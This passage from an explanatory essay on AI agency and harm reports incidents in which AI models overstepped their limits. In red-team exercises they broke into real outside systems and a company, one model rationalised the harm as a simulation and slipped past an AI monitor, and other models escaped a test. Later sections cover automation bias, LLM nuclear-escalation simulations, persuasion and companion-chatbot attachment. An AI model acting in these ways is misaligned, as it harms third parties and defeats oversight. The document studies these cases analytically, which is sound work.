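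The researchers also reran Mythos 5 many times from the point just before it committed to its plan, changing what it could see. When there were stronger signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, as often as before. It abandoned that route every time only when it was told unambiguously that the target machine was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In another test, a reminder of what the exercise allowed stopped the model in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own steps had followed.

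Mistaking the real world for a simulation does not fully explain the harm Mythos 5 did. If that mistake had been driving its behaviour, mostly correcting it should have made some difference. The talk of simulation looks at least partly like a justification for something the model was already doing. That justification also persuaded an AI monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the actions.

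Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers questioned it partway through, it said the company was real in 89% of cases, but said it had permission to attack the company in 75%. Further proof that the company was real had almost no effect. A notice forbidding access cut how often it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator ended the attack.

Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When the researchers replayed the moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. But when they returned it to the point where it found its target gone, and gave it permission to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it abandoned the task within four steps in every run. Whether the model stops seems to depend heavily on whether its role lets it give up without penalty.

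Anthropic found no single cause. Many of its training tasks are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. The company had also left out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and now considers this a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions, this time with internet access that the UK's AI Security Institute had given it on purpose rather than through a faulty connection.

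### Was the harm the models' own?

On the weak reading of what makes a selection a machine's own, Mythos 5 chose to publish its package on the real PyPI, since nobody had specified that step. When its first attempts failed, it kept looking for new ways to publish, over more than a thousand actions. In that respect it resembles the trading program that opens a second account. But it was working towards a goal Anthropic had given it, it did not try to hide what it had done, and its assigned role was to attack things. A stricter philosopher could say that the model selected the means while people supplied everything that would make the attack an act of aggression.

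Shkolnikov takes this view of another case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He regards it as strong evidence of what the models can do and how hard they are to control, but not of malice. The prompt supplied the objective, and the program around the models called them repeatedly until an outside condition ended the run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the *harness* and defines an agent of this kind as a model plus its harness.

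The early version of Opus 4.6 shows why the distinction is useful. When it recognised that its task had become impossible, it used a command to give up, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. The model tried seven more times, and the harness kept calling it until it had used up its allowance of text. Much of what looked like determination therefore came from the harness. But the harness does not explain the choice of whose machine to break into.

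How much of the harm we attribute to the model, the harness and the company affects whom we blame and what we fix, but the owner of the machine that was broken into faced the same intruder regardless.

### What would show that role-play predicts real behaviour?

Whether models will behave in deployment as they do in staged scenes is a separate empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 did more harm when it said that the situation was real. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, the models did severe harm only when they said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

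These findings are compatible if "this is a test" and "this is a simulation" suggest different roles to a model. A model that writes that someone is testing its ethics has a reason to play a good character, while one that writes that its victims are props has one less reason to hold back. If so, we cannot estimate the rate of harm in real life by simply adjusting the rate in staged scenes up or down.

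Researchers could learn more by deciding at random which runs contain signs of reality, as Anthropic did when it replayed the incidents, instead of only sorting runs by what the model says. They should also vary the story while keeping the choice the same, comparing a dull version with a dramatic one. If a model breaks an explicit rule as readily in a story about desserts as in one about blackmail, the drama is not what makes it misbehave. Researchers should also vary the character while keeping the incentives fixed, to find out whether a harmful choice depends on one role.

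Even so, a staged test can fail as evidence because it is staged. Anthropic concedes that when a model in its simulation of the incident says that nothing is real, the model is right. The decisive evidence would be a successful forecast, in which researchers use staged tests to predict how often each model will do a certain kind of harm in ordinary use, publish the prediction, and compare it with records of what the deployed models did. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not indicate that anything as serious as the Mythos 5 incident was likely.

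Such a comparison also needs the right denominator, which is the number of times a model playing the role could have done real harm and stood to gain from it within the script. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four. But the transcripts came from tests, training and similar internal work, and in most of them the model probably had no way of reaching an outside system, so dividing by the total could make the role seem less dangerous than it is.

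## Does a machine need authority to decide before it is dangerous?

A machine can do harm where nobody has given it authority. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into companies that had given them none. But the models needed some initial access, which Anthropic provided by letting them run commands on a computer that turned out to have an internet connection. Most harmful machines get their initial access in a similar way, from people who let their output have real effects.

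A machine has *formal authority* when its output takes effect at once, as a sell order does when it reaches a stock exchange. It has *effective authority* when a person must approve the output but in practice goes along with it. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described a similar split inside companies. A manager may have the right to decide but will usually approve whatever a subordinate proposes if the subordinate knows far more about the matter.

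We can measure a machine's effective authority by how often the final decision would have been different if the machine's output had been different. If a doctor always accepts a computer's recommendation, the computer has as much power as if it wrote the prescriptions, but it has none if the doctor would prescribe the same drug whatever it recommended.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a program nobody meant to run. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled its case against the firm, the problem began in 2003.

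Knight's routing software split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares as it traded them and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software, which left Power Peg with no way to stop. Knight did not test the feature again after the move.

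In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was switched on by a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on an old feature called Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

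When trading began at 9.30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

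In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

Power Peg had less decision-making capacity than the sell algorithm of 2010, which at least responded to how busy the market was. It did this much damage because its orders went directly to the exchange and took effect immediately. The damage was accidental, and Power Peg had no means of preventing Knight's staff from disconnecting the router. They could have done so at any moment, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no procedure telling them when to disconnect. Wiener had warned of this problem in 1960.

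### When a person has to approve

An obvious remedy is to make a person approve each decision. This gives less protection if that person is prone to *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

The clearest test with a language model comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of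 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the other three. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46%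 when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The AI product did not exist, so the suggestions had authority in practice only because the radiologists thought a machine had made them.

People also benefit from following a machine's advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources. Before giving a final answer, the doctors judged whether the sources supported CORA's. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought a source supported CORA's answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no such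 support. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but the results suggest that checking the sources can itself lead a careful person to accept a wrong answer.

Other studies find weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above a threshold. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% cannot be compared with CORA's 15 in 23, because it counts every assessment, including those where the advice was right.

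*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment. They did little better than chance. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show how they would have handled a bad one.

The way an organisation sets up the work affects how much authority the machine gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI system's suggestions were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of 72 doctors saw a traffic-light rating beside each recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, along with a note on its usual accuracy. They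 scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so some of the authority may have moved to those models.

### Where the law draws the line

European law originally protected people mainly against machines with formal authority to decide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand that a human step in. A strict reading of "solely" would let a bank avoid the rule by paying a clerk to click "refuse" whenever the computer recommended it.

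In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had turned down an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court handling the case found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The EU court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

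The ruling treats effective authority as a kind of decision, though the court did not say how strong the influence has to be. The UK test concerns the human's role instead of the score's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, and a decision there now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act also permits many more automated decisions than before, provided that people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records. These rules took effect in February 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, so that a company could automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have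 made it.

Automation bias makes the term "meaningful" hard to apply. The doctors in Chanda's study read the sources, thought about them and were free to disagree, which would surely count as meaningful involvement. They still gave up correct answers because of a machine's mistake. An organisation could test how much authority its software has in practice by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

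### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. If those governments keep their word, no language model will have formal authority over a launch there. A model could still gain authority in practice, through its advice or through work earlier in the process. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that such models might summarise documents for leaders or predict an adversary's moves.

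In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model chose any of the eight that involved a concession. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of games. Payne also reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95% figure only for threats.

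All-out war broke out in three games. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it in one. In the other two, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, and a rule that simulated accidents turned that move into all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the scenarios also differed in other ways.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had a language model advise a country on a single decision. The country could destroy its rival without any risk of retaliation. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. When neither side was ahead, the rates were 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which of the two languages to reason in. With the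 strike again unnecessary, the model recommended a launch in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often brought up civilians and morality, though the prompt mentioned neither.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models what a state should do in 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the state and the wording. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the model might give different advice if asked again.

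GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in at least 93% of runs in each of Touchent's conditions, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen's crisis questions. The figures count different things, but the gap is still large. Because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, Touchent presented the crisis as a move in an academic game and told the models that the leadership expected to win. Payne's games gave each model many turns in which to escalate. Jensen's scenarios required one choice from a list and had no winner. Any rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear war is therefore meaningful only alongside a description of how it was asked.

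These simulations show that a model can produce such advice, and that a deadline or a change of language may alter it. They do not show how often it would do so in a defence ministry, where nobody would present the crisis as a board game. We also do not know how people would answer Jensen's questions, because the researchers collected no human answers. The studies also did not include a person who receives the advice. To measure a model's effective authority in a crisis, researchers would have to give many teams of officials the same scenario, choose at random which option the model recommends to each team, and see whether the teams follow the recommendation. The trial in Pakistan did this for diagnosis, but its results may not apply to a cabinet, where several advisers argue and everyone understands the stakes.

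### Danger without machine agency

Some writers think most of the danger lies in machines' authority or in how people use them. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. They complain that the papers often imagine machines as rivals to people and rarely discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to pay more attention to how institutions use AI.

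Bishop, who accepts the Chinese room argument and still fears automated weapons, would agree with the emphasis. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he gives two further reasons why computers will never match the human mind. He argues, much like Searle on the molecules in a wall, that if running a program could produce consciousness, a cup of tea would contain countless conscious minds. He also follows the physicist Roger Penrose in holding that mathematicians see truths no algorithm could reach. The AI proofs of 2026 count heavily against this claim if it is a prediction about which theorems machines will prove. But his fear that two such weapons could turn a small incident into a war does not depend on that claim.

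The threat Bishop describes is mostly an accident made possible by formal authority, as Knight's was, but it involves machine guns. Neither weapon would choose the resulting war, which would be hard to stop because of its speed, not because either machine would resist. A government could avoid such a war by letting only people decide when to fire, provided they did more than approve whatever appeared on the screen.

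A machine might instead supply great skill while people do the planning, a possibility Bales and colleagues also mention. Carlsmith looked for capability, planning and strategic awareness in one system, but people and software could divide these between them. Suppose an intelligence agency has software that is superb at breaking into networks and at persuasion but has no plans of its own. Officers choose the targets, decide when to hide and work out how to respond if someone notices. The agency could gain enormous power over everyone else even though its software never sought any. Similarly, people chose the target and planned the operation for Stuxnet, the sophisticated computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

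The boundary between the officers and the software matters for prevention, even if the two together meet all of Carlsmith's conditions. Officers have to communicate, they can direct only so many systems at once, and police or foreign governments can find them. This is misuse on an extraordinary scale, but there are at least people who can be held to the laws against it. The argument originally seemed urgent largely because skilled software was expected to arrive well before software that could plan. The agents that did months of engineering work in 2026 suggest that the interval may be short.

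*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their economies and governments as machines replace them, even if no machine seeks power and no person misuses one. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. A state that depends on oil revenue has less reason to, and the same might be true of one that depended on taxes from automated companies. Each step could look sensible, since a firm that kept human managers would lose business to one that used cheaper and faster machines. People might still have the formal authority to chair boards and sign laws after losing most of their effective authority.

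Sceptics can reply that people who still vote and own the companies could take these decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder over time, because a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals, and because the companies that profit from automation would influence politics and culture. They are describing where present trends might lead, and so far most institutions still depend heavily on people. Their argument would apply even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

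This danger doesn't fit neatly into the categories of accident, misuse and distinctive threat. No fault causes it and nobody selects the outcome, so it is neither a typical accident nor misuse. Like a distinctive threat, it is hard to stop, but the difficulty comes from competition between firms and states rather than from a machine's own choice of means, so we will miss it if we look only for a machine that selects harm.

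### Who answers for a decision nobody made?

Nobody at Knight Capital decided to buy $3.5 billion of shares. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn will make such cases common and create a *responsibility gap*. He reasoned that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee how it would behave. The makers and users of a learning machine often lack this control and foresight, because its behaviour comes partly from experience they did not choose. Blaming the machine makes no sense either if Keshet is right that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself. So we must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. In 2007 Robert Sparrow took a stricter view of autonomous weapons, arguing that it is wrong to fight with a weapon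 if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.

Critics think Matthias asks for too much foresight. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. The owner of the trading program may not have foreseen the second account, but could have foreseen that a program told to make money would do things nobody had listed. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that we already accept some harm for which nobody is to blame. Society sets a standard of reliability for bridges and medicines, and if one meets it and still kills someone, it may be nobody's fault. Deborah Johnson adds that the gap depends on which duties people decide to attach to those who build and run the technology, not on the technology itself.

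The Knight case supports Johnson. The SEC did not need to identify anyone who had decided on the trades, because its rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent mistaken orders. The SEC announced that the firm would pay $12 million in the regulator's first case under that rule (SEC, 2013, *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule*). Courts can also refuse to let an organisation blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

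Fines and compensation do not meet every demand after a serious harm. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, has described a *retribution gap*. When somebody has died, people want to punish whoever did it, but if a machine selected the means, there may be no one who deserves that punishment. Someone whose father died because of a machine's error may also want an explanation and an apology from whoever made the decision. An apology from the company's lawyer, or from a chatbot that produces the right words, is not the same. The difference between functional and genuine agency therefore matters here in a way it did not for predicting harm. A machine that could really understand what it had done, and accept it as its own act, might be able to answer for it.

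People may also close the gap by blaming whoever is nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A person who approves a machine's decisions can easily become one. If a hospital disciplines the doctor who signed off on a chatbot's mistake, the managers who bought the chatbot and allowed five minutes to check each case have less reason to replace it or allow more time.

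## Can an imitation of a person be dangerous because people believe it?

People confided in ELIZA, the chatbot that Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, even though it controlled no machinery and had no authority over anybody. In its best-known role, it answered roughly as a psychotherapist might. It looked for a keyword in what the user had typed and applied a rule for that word. One rule turned "I am X" into "How long have you been X", and in a 1966 paper quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Weizenbaum noted that it did so "independently of the meaning" of X. When no rule applied, ELIZA printed a stock phrase such as "please go on". The therapist role suited the program because a therapist can turn a patient's words back into questions while knowing very little about the patient's life.

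Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time. In a 1967 account that Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce, he wrote that she knew she was talking to a machine, but that she asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences. He later concluded that a very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

This story is weak evidence. Berry and Ciston found that the sample conversation Weizenbaum published differs from earlier versions in the archives. In a printout from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, but in the published text it is her mother. They wondered whether the women in his accounts were composites of several users, though they later wrote that they were fairly sure of the secretary's name. Asking for privacy also isn't a sign of delusion, since people shut the door to write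 a diary without thinking that the diary understands them. But if the story is true, someone can confide in a program while knowing that it is a program.

### Counterfeit people

Dennett, who spent decades defending the idea that a machine could have beliefs, called in 2023 for a ban on machines that pass for people. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his article in The Atlantic, which describes "counterfeit people" as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He said that, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce. Forged money harms whoever accepts it and also makes shopkeepers suspicious of real notes. Dennett expected fake people to damage trust in a similar way, even if we learned reliable ways to expose them. He also feared that they would exploit our anxieties until we agreed to policies that left us open to more manipulation, or stopped paying attention altogether. In his view,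 this would corrupt the informed consent of the governed, on which democracy depends.

He based his remedy on banknotes too. Most currencies carry a pattern that protects them from copying, and he wanted AI companies to mark their output similarly so that phones and computers could warn the user. He proposed severe penalties for removing the mark and liability for any misuse of the products.

Several Daily Nous readers thought Dennett had undermined his own case. They asked why a convincing chatbot would be a counterfeit person if, as he held, a thing has beliefs whenever it is useful to treat it as having them. Another reader answered that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person. This seems right. A chatbot's claim to be a widowed engineer with a daughter in Leeds is false whether or not the chatbot has beliefs.

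Science Focus' *AI becoming sentient is risky, but that’s not the big threat* argues that language models can't have experiences, since they have no bodies in contact with the world, but that they can still be dangerous, because "an impostor can be more dangerous than a competitor". In the essay's thought experiment, aliens let us choose whether they invade or leave the planet alone after replacing us with doppelgangers that eat, talk and work but never have an original thought. The essay warns that we may turn ourselves into these doppelgangers by letting software plan our stories and form our opinions.

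This danger differs from Dennett's because nobody has to be fooled. A novelist who lets a program invent every plot knows that it is a program, but still loses the habit of inventing plots because the program's work looks good enough to use. The novelist would lose the habit just as quickly with a conscious ghostwriter, so the machine's lack of a mind does not cause the damage.

### Passing for human

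In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they can pass for people in conversation. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran his test with recent language models in a 2025 study, since published in a scientific journal. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, usually for five minutes, and then said which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students and others recruited online.

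If judges could not tell the difference, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so it seemed human more often than the real people did. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56%, too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Both scores depended on a prompt that told the model to play a particular kind of person with a particular way of writing. Without it, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and Llama 38%. ELIZA scored 23%, slightly more than the much more capable GPT-4o at 21%.

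Bergen thinks the winning models succeeded by making mistakes as a person would, and that they were better at acting human than at working out what acting human required. This fits the idea that language models play roles, but their need for instructions gives people little protection, because a swindler can write the instructions in a few minutes and use them on every victim. The judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, while someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger has no such warning.

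Speech may be harder to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud, and human judges classified about 73% of the conversations correctly. AI models averaged only 45% as judges, and the best reached 63%, so they may not be reliable enough for people who want software to detect machines posing as humans.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The part of Dennett's fear that researchers have tested most thoroughly is influence over people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment groups then discussed the statement with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and everyone rated their agreement again.

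Conversations averaged nine minutes and typically moved people by about 9 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. From their results, the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move people by 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.

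Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. In another method, the system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build an effective persuader that no AI company controls.

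The researchers also compared eight strategies. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens sympathetically and talks about personal experience, did worse than that simple instruction. So the models' advantage came mainly from making many claims quickly, rather than from imitating a caring person.

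Models also made more false claims when they made more claims overall. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

These effects are large for political persuasion, but the participants were paid to take a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would choose to sit through long, dense arguments with a machine in ordinary life.

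### Growing attached to a machine

People do choose to spend time with companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. The most informative experiment on these chatbots comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside a language model that made the model seek a relationship with the user by joking, showing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, then randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

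The warm versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but their lead shrank to 4 points after 20 sessions. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that warmth caused one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when warm versions that discussed emotional topics were compared with cold ones that discussed politics.

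The warmth had no measurable effect on loneliness, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, because the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that peak.

Two other randomised studies had less worrying results. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. At equal amounts of use, people who talked to an expressive voice became less dependent than those who typed, which is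 evidence against the idea that a more human manner always creates more dependence.

Heavy users in Fang's study were lonelier, more dependent and saw other people less. But the researchers did not control how long anyone used the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so we can learn little from it about someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot.

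### The Character.AI cases

The most serious claims about companion chatbots come from lawsuits against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide after months of talking to one of these characters. She alleged that the company had designed its product to keep children emotionally involved and had failed to protect them. Other families later sued too, claiming that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

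None of this is a finding that a chatbot caused a death. In 2025 a judge let most of Garcia's case proceed, but at that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family, which leaves the cause undecided. The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 doesn't settle it either, since Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company was also struggling to make money.

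Two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety and privacy. In their notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they put the number of monthly users above 20 million and allege that the company marketed the product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks".

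The randomised studies cannot confirm or refute these claims. Their participants were supervised adults, and a study of a few thousand people would probably miss a harm that affected one user in 100,000. Among 20 million users, a harm that rare would still affect 200 people.

### Is this only human deception with a new tool?

People have always lied to one another, and a chatbot used for fraud or propaganda is largely no more dangerous in its own right than a telephone. In Hackenburg's experiments, people chose the opinion and told the model to argue for it. Jones and Bergen told their models to pass for human. A criminal who gave a model similar instructions would be misusing a tool, in the terms used for accidents and weapons.

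Still, the tool makes more deception possible. A fraudster could always send the same letter to a million people, but could hold a real conversation with only a few of them at a time. Conversation works best, and software can provide it at little cost. Victims' attention is still limited, so not every attempt will succeed, but a fraud can be profitable even if it rarely works.

Personal tailoring has had less effect than many people feared. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models information about a participant's views and background, persuasion rose by an average of less than half a point. In Kirk's experiment, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment. People who used the warm versions thought the model was adapting to them even when it had no memory of them. These studies used political arguments and casual talk, though, and did not test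 the kind of tailored lie a fraudster can tell with the name of your bank and a recording of your son's voice.

The sceptic's comparison is weakest when nobody intends the effect. Weizenbaum did not set out to make his secretary confide in a program. Kirk and colleagues suggest that something similar now happens through training. Developers commonly train their models towards the answers people prefer in short conversations, where warmth is most appealing. A model can therefore become steadily better at creating attachment without anyone telling it to or lying. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Harm caused this way would be closer to an accident than to fraud, at least until the developer learned of it and carried on.

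A machine could also pose as a person without being told to, because doing so helped it finish a task. This would be a distinctive threat and would require more capability than following a script. The models in the 2025 Turing test seemed poor at working out how to pass without help, but newer models may be better.

### Does the harm depend on believing in a mind?

Some harms occur only because a person believes the imitation. A father who sends money to a voice he takes for his daughter's would not send it if he knew a computer was speaking.

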